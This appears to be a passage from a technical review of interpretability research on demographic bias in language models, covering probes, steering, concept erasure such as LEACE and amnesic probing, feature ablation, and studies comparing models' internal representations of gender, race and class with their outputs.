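In the invented example from the first section, the difference-of-means probe had weights (4, 2) and gave a score of 8 to a message with activation (1, 2). Steering with α = −0.5 changes the activation to (1, 2) − (2, 1) = (−1, 1), which scores −2, so the probe labels the message cold. Erasure instead gives (1, 2) − (8/20) × (4, 2) = (−0.6, 1.2), which scores 0.

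Steering shows whether a direction can change the output, and erasure shows whether the output depends on it. *What gives you away* used activation patching, which copies activations from the model's run on one text into its run on another. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), patching tests whether the copied information is sufficient to produce a behaviour.

### Erasing a property completely

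Projecting out one probe's direction often leaves information that a new probe could use. In the invented example, ridge regression with λ = 4 gave weights of (0.33, 0). Projecting out that direction sets the first activation value to zero but leaves the second, which is 2 and 0 for the warm messages and 0 and −2 for the cold ones. A new probe could use the second value to order most pairs correctly.

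Iterative null-space projection deals with this by repeating the projection. Researchers fit a linear classifier, project out its directions, fit another classifier to what remains, and continue until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label. In the example, a second round would also remove the second value, erasing the information about warmth along with everything else in the activation.

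Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, found a gentler method. They proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no property, projecting out the difference of means achieves this by removing a single direction, a method known as mean projection. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) achieves it with the smallest average squared change to the activations. Let δ be the difference between the two classes' averages, μ the overall average, and Σ a table of how the activation values vary together. For a yes-or-no property, LEACE computes

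h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

The table applies both methods to the four labelled messages.

| Message | Original activation | After mean projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | (3, 2) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| Warm | (1, 0) | (0.2, −0.4) | (−1, −1) |
| Cold | (−1, 0) | (−0.2, 0.4) | (1, 1) |
| Cold | (−3, −2) | (0.2, −0.4) | (−1, −1) |

After either mean projection or LEACE, the warm messages have the same activations as the cold ones, so no probe can tell them apart. But LEACE changes the activations less, with an average squared change of 5 compared with 6.8 for mean projection, and it keeps the two messages within each class farther apart. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out a direction is equivalent to LEACE when the activation values average zero, vary equally and are uncorrelated, which is rarely true of real activations.

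### What survives erasure

LEACE's guarantee concerns the losses that methods such as logistic and ridge regression minimise. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that AUC can still differ from chance when two classes have equal averages. Suppose three warm messages score 1 and a fourth scores −3, while every cold message scores 0. Both averages are zero, but a random warm message outscores a random cold one 75% of the time.

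Nonlinear information can remain too. If warm messages scored 2 or −2 and cold ones scored 1 or −1, the averages would be equal, but the distance from zero would separate the classes perfectly. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear, so they could use such a pattern. Belrose and colleagues suspect that it is infeasible to remove all nonlinear information without damaging the activations unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

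Their test on biographies shows another limit of LEACE. They erased gender from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and had a classifier predict each person's profession. Its accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between women and men in how often it identified their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased activations, the gap rose to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the average activations for women and men across all biographies, not within each profession, so a new classifier can still find differences between female and male nurses.

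### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from the model's activations and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. Before erasing a property, they checked that a probe could decode it. In their main test, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before erasure was about 94%.

A probe correctly predicted whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. Erasing this information slightly improved the model's word prediction, from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across six linguistic properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for word prediction was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase result is a clear example of information that can be decoded from a layer but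 apparently isn't used there.

Accuracy dropped much more when erasing a property required removing more directions. To erase grammatical relations, such as whether a noun is a verb's subject, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, and accuracy fell to 7%. Removing 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so most of the drop was not specific to grammar.

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the test with the gentler methods. The table shows BERT's accuracy after erasure, with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

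| Erasure method | Grammatical relations | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-space projection | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With null-space projection, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions for the property itself in two of the three cases. With the gentler methods, erasing a property always did more damage than removing random directions, so BERT seems to use all three properties. But the effect of erasing grammatical relations was only 7 to 15 percentage points with these methods, compared with an estimate of 85 from null-space projection.

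Another control gives the erased labels back to the model and retrains the layers that follow the erasure. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels can explain why it fell. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after null-space projection, which must have removed something else.

Erasing a property at one layer may also not be enough, because later layers can rebuild it from other positions in the text. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to every layer in turn. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, erasing parts of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions had no effect. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24 bits, which would have greatly exaggerated the importance of parts of speech.

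In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) found a related mismatch during training. In two Pythia models, linguistic properties usually became steadily easier to decode, but the training loss was often most sensitive to a property's directions early on.

Parts of speech affect almost every next word, so overall prediction error is a good way to detect whether a model uses them. But a user's apparent warmth or class might affect only a few kinds of reply, such as advice about money or work. Erasing that information from the activations could change the replies that matter for fairness without changing the overall error.

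### What a change in the output shows

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can affect the output. But if the steering is much stronger than the differences between ordinary messages, those differences may not have the same effect. In the invented example, the four labelled messages score between −16 and 16, and steering with α = 3 changes a score by 3 × (w·w) = 60, nearly twice that range. A friendlier reply at that strength would be weak evidence of how the model responds to a slightly friendlier user. Steering should therefore change the score by no more than the typical difference between the classes in real text. SCoUT's steering setting of 30 is hard to interpret without such a comparison.

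The direction may also represent more than the concept it is named after. If w and another direction v both have length one, steering by αw changes the score along v by α(v·w). Klein's directions for good food and good service overlapped so much that steering towards good food would move the service score 65–83% as far as the food score. Steering along a warmth direction that overlaps this much with politeness could change replies through politeness alone. Measuring how steering affects related properties helps detect this.

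Steering with random directions of the same length is a useful control, because almost any large change to the activations will alter the output. Researchers also need to check that the text remains fluent. For example, when Neplenbroek and colleagues steered most strongly, the model produced broken text, which is hardly evidence about how it normally uses gender.

Steering can work in only one direction. In *Micro-experiment*, a small test on Gemma 2 2B, weak steering against female-related features changed the output from "woman" to "man", but steering five to ten times as strong against male-related features did not produce a female word. The author suggests that the model treats people as male by default, although the likely gender seemed to vary by language.

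The main difficulty with erasure is removing the whole concept without damaging others. Removing more directions makes it less likely that the concept survives, but more likely that the output changes for unrelated reasons. A newer method, SPLINCE, is designed to ease this trade-off by preserving how the activations vary with a chosen task label. If an erasure has no effect on the output, the model may not use the information, or it may have another copy that the erasure missed.

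### Which parts of a probe's direction affect the answer?

A probe's direction can mix features that affect the output with features that don't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two kinds in Gemma 2 9B. They gave the model true and false statements, told it to answer incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

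They divided the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of many directions, few of which are active at once. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activity fᵢ, then

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

Tiwari and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features by how closely their directions aligned with the probe, using the size of w·dᵢ. They also ranked them by how much a small change in each feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two top-100 lists shared 12 features. About 0.6 would be expected by chance, so the rankings were related, but not closely.

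They then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each and counted how many answers flipped. Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the removals hadn't simply broken the model.

| What they removed | Answers that flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% | complete |
| Features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
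| Features high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Removing the probe's direction flipped 18% of the answers, so the direction does affect behaviour, despite the paper's title. The probe's weights alone were not enough to identify the important features because they leave out how active each feature is. A feature with w·d = 3 and activity 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, while one with w·d = 1 and activity 2 adds 2. Removing the features in the second row, which were chosen using activity as well, flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction.

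Low activity can't be the full explanation, though. Removing the most aligned features changed the probe's score three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Removing a feature also changes the activation in ways that the probe doesn't measure, and some of these changes may affect the answer.

On statements that hadn't been used to choose the features, features high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, and features high only in the probe's ranking flipped 8.5%. The difference in the abstract is larger, at up to 27% compared with 6%. The model changed 12% of its 710 original "True" answers to "False" and 4% of its 90 original "False" answers to "True". Tiwari and colleagues stress the raw counts, 86 and 4, which exaggerate the difference because the model had originally answered "True" more often.

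The study's main analysis leaves out logistic regression probes because their most important features depended on the penalty. A probe trained with a strong penalty shared almost none of its top 30 features with a probe trained without one, although both were at least 98% accurate on their training data. A researcher who looked for "warmth features" in a single logistic regression probe could have the same problem. The study covers only one layer of one model, and its results on truth may not apply to warmth or gender.

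### Looking for stereotypes in heads and neurons

D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, tried to find and remove the components responsible for stereotypes in GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. The tests used StereoSet, in which each text has a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. For example, "The Hispanic is usually" can continue with "dirty", "clean" or "paper".

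In the first experiment, D'Souza looked for neurons (single activation values) in GPT-2 that responded more to stereotypes. D'Souza scored each neuron by dividing its activation for the stereotyped word by its activation for each of the other two words, then averaging the two ratios. The highest score was about 708,000, but a ratio like this becomes very large whenever the denominator is close to zero. For example, dividing an ordinary activation of 0.7 by 0.000001 gives 700,000.

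D'Souza then zeroed the top 100 neurons of each of three types, one neuron at a time. On average, this made the stereotyped words only 0.01–0.03% less likely, and in 41–51% of cases it made them more likely. This is weak evidence that no single neuron matters, because the ratio was a poor way to choose which neurons to test.

The second experiment used a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers. The probe took the attention-head outputs for a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped text and predicted which was which. Accuracy was about 73% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama. D'Souza estimated each component's contribution to the probe with Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a component over many random orders. Removing the top 20% of heads, or about 5% of the neurons, reduced the probe's accuracy to chance.

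Zeroing the most important neurons in the models themselves had much less effect. StereoSet's stereotype score is the percentage of items for which a model assigns the stereotyped text a higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

| | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | about 73% | about 80% |
| Stereotype score before removal | 55.97 | 58.22 |
| Stereotype score after removal | 55.85 | 57.68 |
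| Preference for meaningful text before removal | 90.78 | 91.14 |
| Preference for meaningful text after removal | 90.66 | 90.97 |

Llama improved by 0.54 points, or about 23 of the 4,229 items. D'Souza reports no comparison with random neurons for this test, so even that small change may have nothing to do with stereotypes.

D'Souza's explanation is that stereotypes are spread redundantly across the network. In an invented example with four activation values, the bias direction is (1, 1, 0, 0) and the activation is (1.3, 0.7, 0.2, 0.3), so the strength of the bias is (1.3 + 0.7)/2 = 1. Removing neurons that contribute (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0) lowers the strength only to 0.5, and the remaining bias still reaches the output.

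That could be right, but the probe's collapse doesn't show that the removed neurons contained all the information it needed. A probe trained on complete activations may fail when some values become zero, even if a new probe could succeed with the remaining values. Refitting the probe after each removal, as in null-space projection, would test whether the remaining values are enough.

The probe may also have detected something simpler than stereotypes. A classifier that used only GPT-2's initial word vectors, before any layer had processed them, was also 73% accurate. D'Souza concludes that the stereotypes are already present in those vectors, but the classifier could have learned which words tend to appear in stereotyped texts, such as "dirty", without connecting them to any group. Removing neurons that detect unpleasant words wouldn't necessarily change which groups the model associates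 with those words.

### Tracing an inferred gender through neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated each neuron's contribution to the model's output by multiplying its activation by the output's sensitivity to that activation. They calculated the sensitivity using a simplified version of the model. In one grammar test, they fixed all but about 200 neurons at their average activations, and Llama 3.1 8B kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form.

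Arora and colleagues then applied the method to inferences about users. In one example, a user mentions lifting heavy weights at the gym and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about themselves. The researchers wrote the beginning of the answer, up to the gender field, and the model filled in "Male". They looked for neurons whose contributions differed between male, female and non-binary users.

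| Neuron | Average contribution for the named group | For the other groups | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male (layer 24) | 5.2% | 1.0% | 1.00 |
| Female (layer 25) | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0.90 |
| Non-binary (layer 20) | 2.7% | 0.1% | 1.00 |

Automatically generated descriptions link the neuron for male users to gender markers and the one for non-binary users to LGBTQ+ identities. These matches are encouraging, but Arora and colleagues chose the neurons with the most extreme AUCs and report no test on new users. They also found that information about the user doesn't stay at a fixed position in the text, which is a problem for probes that read only one token.

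Arora and colleagues call their dataset relatively contrived because the infobox forces the model to state a gender. The neurons may help choose the word "Male" without playing any part in ordinary replies. If the same user asked for a training plan, the model might never produce a gender.

They steered neurons in a different task, but not the gender neurons. They asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of a single neuron by values from 0 to 2. This changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases, for example from Austin to Texas. The same experiment on the gender neurons, with users who ask for exercise advice, would show whether the inferred gender affects the advice.

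## Evidence from comparing internal representations with outputs

A model could give women and men equally good answers while its activations still linked men more closely with expertise. To find such a gap, researchers have to measure both the activations and the answers of the same model. Fuentes and Mueller (2026) did this for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* and concluded that behavioural tests underestimate the demographic associations inside a model.

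### The expertise direction

Fuentes and Mueller wrote two sets of sentences in which users describe how well they know a topic. Experts write things like "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and novices write that they are just starting to learn. The expertise direction e is the difference of means between the expert and novice sentences at a middle layer, and a message's expertise score is

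E = h·e / ‖e‖

where h is the activation of the last token. The sentences are about expertise in general and have no demographic labels, so the direction is unlikely to have picked up a gender or race stereotype from its training data.

The test messages were questions people might ask at work. GPT-5 wrote 100 for each of 20 common American occupations, 25 at each of four experience levels (0, 2, 10 and 20 years). The researchers then added a sentence about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer."

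For nearly all of the 20 occupations, users who named the relevant occupation scored higher than users who named one from an unrelated field. Adults scored higher than children, and college graduates scored higher than people who had never attended college in two of the three models. So the score responds to facts that should affect an estimate of expertise. But the occupation result could partly reflect how well the added sentence fits the question, because a carpentry question from a carpenter is a more coherent message than one from a nurse.

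### Reading level as a measure of behaviour

People tend to use simpler language with listeners who seem to know less. Fuentes and Mueller expected models to do the same, so they measured the reading level L of each answer as the average of two standard formulas:

Flesch–Kincaid = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Dale–Chall = 15.79 × (share of unfamiliar words) + 0.0496 × (words per sentence)

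An unfamiliar word is one that isn't on a list of words known to American fourth-graders. As a check, the researchers applied L to articles with three versions for English learners. L averaged 8.8 for the elementary versions, 10.0 for the intermediate and 10.7 for the advanced.

Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away lowered it. But the steering was very strong. Adding e once moves the score by ‖e‖, the whole gap between the average expert sentence and the average novice sentence. Fuentes and Mueller added or subtracted 5e (10e in Gemma-2-9B).

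Suppose, for example, that steering by five of these gaps raises the reading level by two grades, and that stating a gender moves the score by a twentieth of one gap. If the effect is proportional, gender should change the reading level by 2 × 0.05/5 = 0.02 grades, too little for anyone to notice. A model can therefore represent people unevenly and still answer them evenly because the difference in representation is small.

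The reading level is also a rather imprecise measure. The answers stopped after 100 tokens, often only enough for an opening line, a heading and a bullet point or two. Adding ten words to the average sentence raises L by about 2.2, more than the difference between the elementary and advanced articles, so the result may depend a lot on whether the software counts a heading as a sentence.

### Do gender and race affect the expertise score?

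Fuentes and Mueller write in their abstract that gender, race and socioeconomic status influence a model's representation of expertise. They contradict this in the caption of their main figure, where they write that they observed no significant differences for gender or race.

The appendices explain part of the contradiction. The figure averages over all 20 occupations, while one appendix compares groups within each occupation and finds differences that vary widely by occupation and model. Differences in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. There are 420 possible comparisons, because each of the 20 occupations in each of the three models allows one between men and women and six between the four racial groups. At the usual 5% threshold, about 21 would be significant by chance even if the groups did not differ, and the paper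 describes no correction for this.

In another appendix, Fuentes and Mueller describe substantial gaps when gender is combined with race. In Gemma-2-9B, Black and Hispanic women had higher expertise scores than the other groups, and white men had considerably lower ones. They report no significance test for these gaps, so the contradiction remains partly unresolved. The safest interpretation is that gender and race affect the score in some occupations and models, with no consistent tendency to favour men or white people.

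Even a real difference between groups wouldn't always be a bias. Fuentes and Mueller treat gender, race and income as irrelevant to expertise once the user's occupation and education are known, but many of their prompts don't state an occupation. A woman who asks a carpentry question is less likely to be a carpenter than a man who asks it, so her gender is weak evidence about her expertise. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, stating a relevant occupation usually reduced the differences between groups, as we would expect if the group had served as a clue to the occupation. In Gemma-2-9B, stating one often increased the differences, which is harder to justify.

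In Gemma-2-9B, low-income users had high expertise scores when they didn't state an occupation, yet high-income users tended to get the more complex answers in all three models. If the expertise direction had caused the difference in reading level, low-income users of Gemma-2-9B should have received the more complex answers. Something else about the phrases "low income" and "high income" probably affected the wording of the answers.

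As with other minimal pairs, a useful control would be to add facts unrelated to expertise, such as "I'm left-handed", and check whether they change the score less than demographic facts do.

### The hiring task

Fuentes and Mueller also gave the models 111 résumés for an IT job and asked whether to hire each candidate. Every résumé appeared in four versions, with names that suggested a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They steered the models along the expertise direction and along a second direction, which they derived from the difference between résumés that suited a job and résumés from other fields.

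| Share of candidates hired | Steered up | No steering | Steered down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, expertise direction | 74.6% | 49.6% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, expertise direction | 78.4% | 78.4% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, expertise direction | 98.9% | 95.3% | 41.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, hiring direction | 50.7% | 48.9% | 39.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, hiring direction | 81.1% | 78.2% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, hiring direction | 100.0% | 95.3% | 2.7% |

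The expertise direction came from sentences about learning a topic, so its effect on hiring is good evidence that the direction represents something broader than those sentences. The effect of the hiring direction is less surprising, because the researchers chose the layer and token at which it most increased the model's preference for "Yes" on 20 of the IT prompts.

Neither result shows that expertise normally decides who gets hired. In Llama, rejected candidates had slightly higher expertise scores than accepted ones. Steering Llama towards collaboration also raised its hiring rate to 100%, and steering it away lowered the rate to 85.4%. The directions for most of these job-related traits overlap heavily, so the expertise direction may largely represent a generally good candidate.

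Hiring rates didn't differ significantly by race or gender, but Fuentes and Mueller conclude that the internal signals behind hiring differ across groups, which would make this a clear case of hidden bias. Their appendix contradicts this conclusion, reporting no significant demographic differences in the scores on either direction.

Candidates with Black names averaged 15.97 on Gemma-2-9B's hiring direction and candidates with white names averaged 15.44, but the model hired 174 of the 222 candidates in each group. The gap may be worth retesting by comparing the two versions of each résumé, which were identical apart from the names. This would be more sensitive than comparing group averages. If the gap held up, it would be the paper's best example of a model representing two groups differently while hiring them at the same rate.

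### From layer to answer in four languages

*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* compares the layers where a stereotype is easiest to decode with the layers that most affect the answer. It covers Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. One test item asks whether a grandson or his grandfather was struggling to book a cab. When the text gave no evidence, Llama's answer was the grandfather in three of the four languages. In Dutch, its answer was still the grandfather after the text stated that the grandson was struggling.

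To estimate each layer's influence on the answer, the researchers ran the model on a "clean" text that included the evidence and on a "corrupted" text that left it out. They then calculated

influence ≈ g·(a_clean − a_corrupted)

where a is the activation at that layer and g measures how sensitive the model's preference for the correct answer is to each activation value. This approximates what activation patching would show without a separate run for every layer.

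Probes worked best in the middle layers, but the estimated influence was highest at the last layer. The two peaks were 53% of the model's depth apart in Llama, 48% in Gemma and 36% in Qwen. The paper interprets this gap as a separation between decoding a stereotype and using it, but the gap doesn't show that the middle layers' information is unused. The late peak would probably appear for almost any property, because the model's answer depends directly on the last token's activation at the final layer, so any difference that affects the answer must be present there. The two methods also used different texts, since the probes read activations from texts that already included an answer.

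In the paper's second, more direct test, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features. They selected features that responded differently to stereotyped answers, removed them one at a time, and then measured bias on a separate benchmark.

| Autoencoder | Features active at once | Average change in bias | Significant reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 50 | −0.055 | 9.6% |
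| Gemma, English | about 158 | −0.016 | 3.1% |
| Llama, multilingual | about 10,827 | +0.0002 | 1.8% |
| Qwen, multilingual | about 26,893 | −0.0008 | 4.3% |

With a two-sided 5% threshold, chance alone would produce significant reductions in about 2.5% of tests, so only the English autoencoder for Llama has a rate clearly above chance. The two Llama rows are for the same model, so the difference between them shows how much the result depends on the autoencoder. When only 50 features are active, each one represents a larger part of the activation. Rebuilding an activation from so few features is also less accurate, and this alone could change the measured bias.

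A feature's response to stereotyped answers poorly predicts how the model will behave without that feature. Removing a feature sometimes made the model more biased. For stereotypes about disability, the average change was +0.280 with Llama's English autoencoder and −0.090 with Gemma's. Only 6–18% of features had similar effects across languages, and none did across social categories.

### How post-training changes impressions

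*Impact of LLM Alignment on Impression Formation in Social Interactions*, which Ala Tak and three colleagues presented at the COLM conference in 2025, suggests that the effects of post-training on behaviour are not very consistent. They should be fairly consistent if post-training teaches a model to keep its associations out of its answers. The paper compares several versions of Llama 3 with different post-training, using GPT-4 as a baseline. The models gave their impressions of people in nearly 26,000 invented events, each with an actor, an action and a recipient, such as a professor praising a student.

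The researchers compared the answers with Affect Control Theory, a sociological theory in which an impression depends on who acted, what they did and to whom. The models' impressions depended overwhelmingly on who acted, and hardly at all on the other two. An impression based on someone's role and not their conduct is close to a stereotype. *How Language Models Form Social Impressions (and what that reveals)* (Tak, 2025) also reports that post-training had inconsistent effects, making some models more extreme and moving others further from the theory's predictions. The comparison covers only the models' stated impressions, so it can't show whether post-training also changed their activations.

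In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 70B directly whether it agreed with associations such as "black" with "revolver", and also asked it to assign the words "black" and "white" to other words. Post-training lowered agreement with the anti-Black associations from 49.6% to 8.1%, but in the word-assignment task, the share of answers linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

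Tests on the activations of the smaller Llama 3 8B suggested an explanation. In the assignment task, the base model represented "black" and "white" about equally as colours and races, while the post-trained model represented them mainly as colours. Replacing these activations with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced the share of biased answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Sun and colleagues conclude that safety training takes effect only when the model represents race.

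The same evidence raises doubts about the test, because if the model treats "black" as a colour, linking it with guilt may reflect colour symbolism rather than beliefs about Black people. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, biased answers fell to 38.5%, below the 50% expected from random choices. The study still shows that post-training can change both how a model represents a word and what it answers.

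### Guessing the gender of a person in a picture

A gap between representation and output can also exist before post-training. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four vision-language models more than 800 pictures of workers whose gender was hidden. The models mostly wrote "the person" when describing the pictures, but when asked to guess the workers' gender, they chose "male" for 72–97% of the babysitters, although 93% of American babysitters are women.

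The researchers measured whether the activations for each part of an image were closer to words like "man" or words like "woman". For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, the activations were closer to the female words in the middle layers but shifted sharply towards the male words near the output. The one base model they tested showed a milder version of this shift, so post-training probably didn't create it.

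Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe the late layers as a filter that removes only female associations. A simpler possibility is that these layers shift every image towards male, which would strengthen male associations and weaken female ones, as the study found. In either case, the middle layers matched the actual workforce better than the answers did for these occupations, so internal associations aren't always more biased than the output.

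### Informal tests of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5

Most models in this research are small enough to run on a university's computers. In 2026, a writer on the LessWrong forum tried similar questions on GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The writer had no access to the models' activations, so these small tests can only compare what the models wrote in different situations.

The models readily used stereotypes in fiction, where surgeons and engineers tended to be men and nurses tended to be women. In stories based only on a name, José earned about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users named José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the answers were all based on $4,000 a month.

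For a stronger test, the writer created two users who never stated their class. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the writer asked each model to estimate their current incomes only afterwards. Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and about $85,000 for the second, roughly a tenfold gap. Its salary advice was $147,500 and $145,000, a difference of about 2%. Claude's results were similar, while GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income.

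Gemini may have inferred a user's class and ignored it, but there are simpler explanations. A good answer to a salary question depends mostly on the job, so Gemini may have had little reason to use the inference. It may also have estimated the incomes only when asked. Its estimates are a kind of self-report, which Deas and McKeown found unreliable in smaller models. Similarly, all 40 answers about chest symptoms recommended medical evaluation regardless of the user's name, but any competent answer would do that.

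Recommendations for books and travel did change. A request with an emoji and exclamation marks got more romance novels, and a blunt one got more science fiction and thrillers. Users who seemed feminine got travel suggestions that stressed safety and wellness, while users who seemed masculine got more surfing and nightlife. The cheerful style may have led to lighter book recommendations regardless of the user's gender. Adding "I'm a man" to the cheerful request would help separate the effect of style from the effect of perceived gender.

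*Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026) finds a similar pattern on a larger scale. Models recommended different venues in the same neighbourhood depending on the user's income, age, sex and residential status. The differences between men and women were small but consistent. Some of the income differences may reflect what users can afford.

The forum writer guesses that post-training lets models use inferred identity for matters of taste but not where it would look like discrimination. Other results fit this guess less well. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026), GPT-4o gave profiles labelled male higher estimates of financial capacity and larger projected gains than those labelled female. Adding the person's district greatly reduced the average gaps. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's tests, GPT-5's career advice also changed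 with the user's favourite sport.

The writer also suggests that stereotypes affect the outputs of smaller models more, because steering three of them towards high socioeconomic status raised their salary recommendations by 141%. But that evidence compares artificial steering in small models with ordinary hints in large ones. When Neplenbroek and colleagues used real conversations, models with 8 to 27 billion parameters also gave demographic groups nearly the same salary advice. Gemma's recommendations for two users who had discussed different topics differed by an average of $1,677 if the users belonged to the same group and $1,681 if they didn't.

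### Why representation and behaviour might differ

Many researchers favour the explanation that post-training keeps an association out of the answer but leaves it in the activations. Models can withhold information in this way. Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) found in *The Alignment Veto* that when models refused sensitive cultural questions, the probabilities they computed for possible answers often matched human surveys better than the answers they gave when they did not refuse. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed selected features from Gemma-2-9B, which reduced its demographic bias without making it worse at recognising groups. So a model can recognise someone's group without using it in a biased way.

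If post-training acts as a gate, the base models should give uneven answers, and post-training should even them out without changing the expertise scores. In Fuentes and Mueller's data, post-training did leave the order of the groups' scores mostly unchanged. But reading levels were already fairly similar across race and gender in the base models, so there was little for a gate to block. For income, post-training introduced a gap in reading level, which is the opposite of what a gate should do.

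A weak effect and an insensitive measure better explain why these models gave similar answers across groups. The first 100 tokens of an answer leave out most of what could differ, such as which options it recommends or what it warns against. In the hiring task, the 95% confidence interval for each group in Gemma-2-2B extended about nine percentage points either side of that group's hiring rate, so a moderate gap could have gone unnoticed. The wording of a test can also affect the results. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) varies the place, year, style and audience of its questions because a model that suppresses a stereotype in one setting may express it in another.

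The probe could also be detecting something other than the concept it is named after. The expertise direction overlaps with directions for several other job-related traits, and in Gemma-2-9B it gives the wrong prediction for income. If the score partly reflects confidence or the wording of the added sentence, a difference in scores between groups without a difference in answers isn't a hidden bias. Some measures of representation do track behaviour, however. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) finds that changes in activations after fine-tuning correlate with changes in behaviour for most of the models and benchmarks it covers.

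To separate these explanations, researchers could give the same minimal pairs to a base model and its post-trained version, and record the expertise score and several features of the full answer. They could then steer the post-trained model by only as much as the demographic cue had moved the score. If the answers still didn't change, the difference in score would probably be too small to matter for that task, or the model might block its effect. If the same small change altered the base model's answers but not the post-trained model's, that would be good evidence that the post-trained model blocks the effect.

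An association that never affects a chatbot's answers can still matter if a company uses the model's activations for something else. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point out that image search, content ranking and automated screening often use a model's internal vectors directly. If a system ranked job applicants by their similarity to an "expert" vector, any demographic difference in that vector would affect the ranking, and post-training the model to write fair answers wouldn't necessarily remove the difference.

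## Fairness concerns and attempted remedies

A link between women and nursing in a model's activations harms people only when it changes an answer, a decision or somebody's opinion, so a probe result on its own is evidence of a risk rather than a harm.

### Three kinds of harm

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) describes two kinds of harm that Solon Barocas and colleagues distinguished in 2017. An allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly denies members of a group important opportunities or resources, such as jobs, loans or housing. A representational harm occurs when a system's output affects how people see a group, and with it the group's standing in society. An example is an image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men.

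A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some groups. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), a review of the research, includes in this harm the extra effort people have to make as a result. It cites work in which speech recognisers had a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and notes that some people change how they talk to compensate.

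The evidence for representational harm is fairly direct, because models write stereotyped stories. The review also includes denying people the chance to identify themselves among representational harms. Gemma came close to this when it stopped repeating Black users' stated race after they talked about Asian or Hispanic topics.

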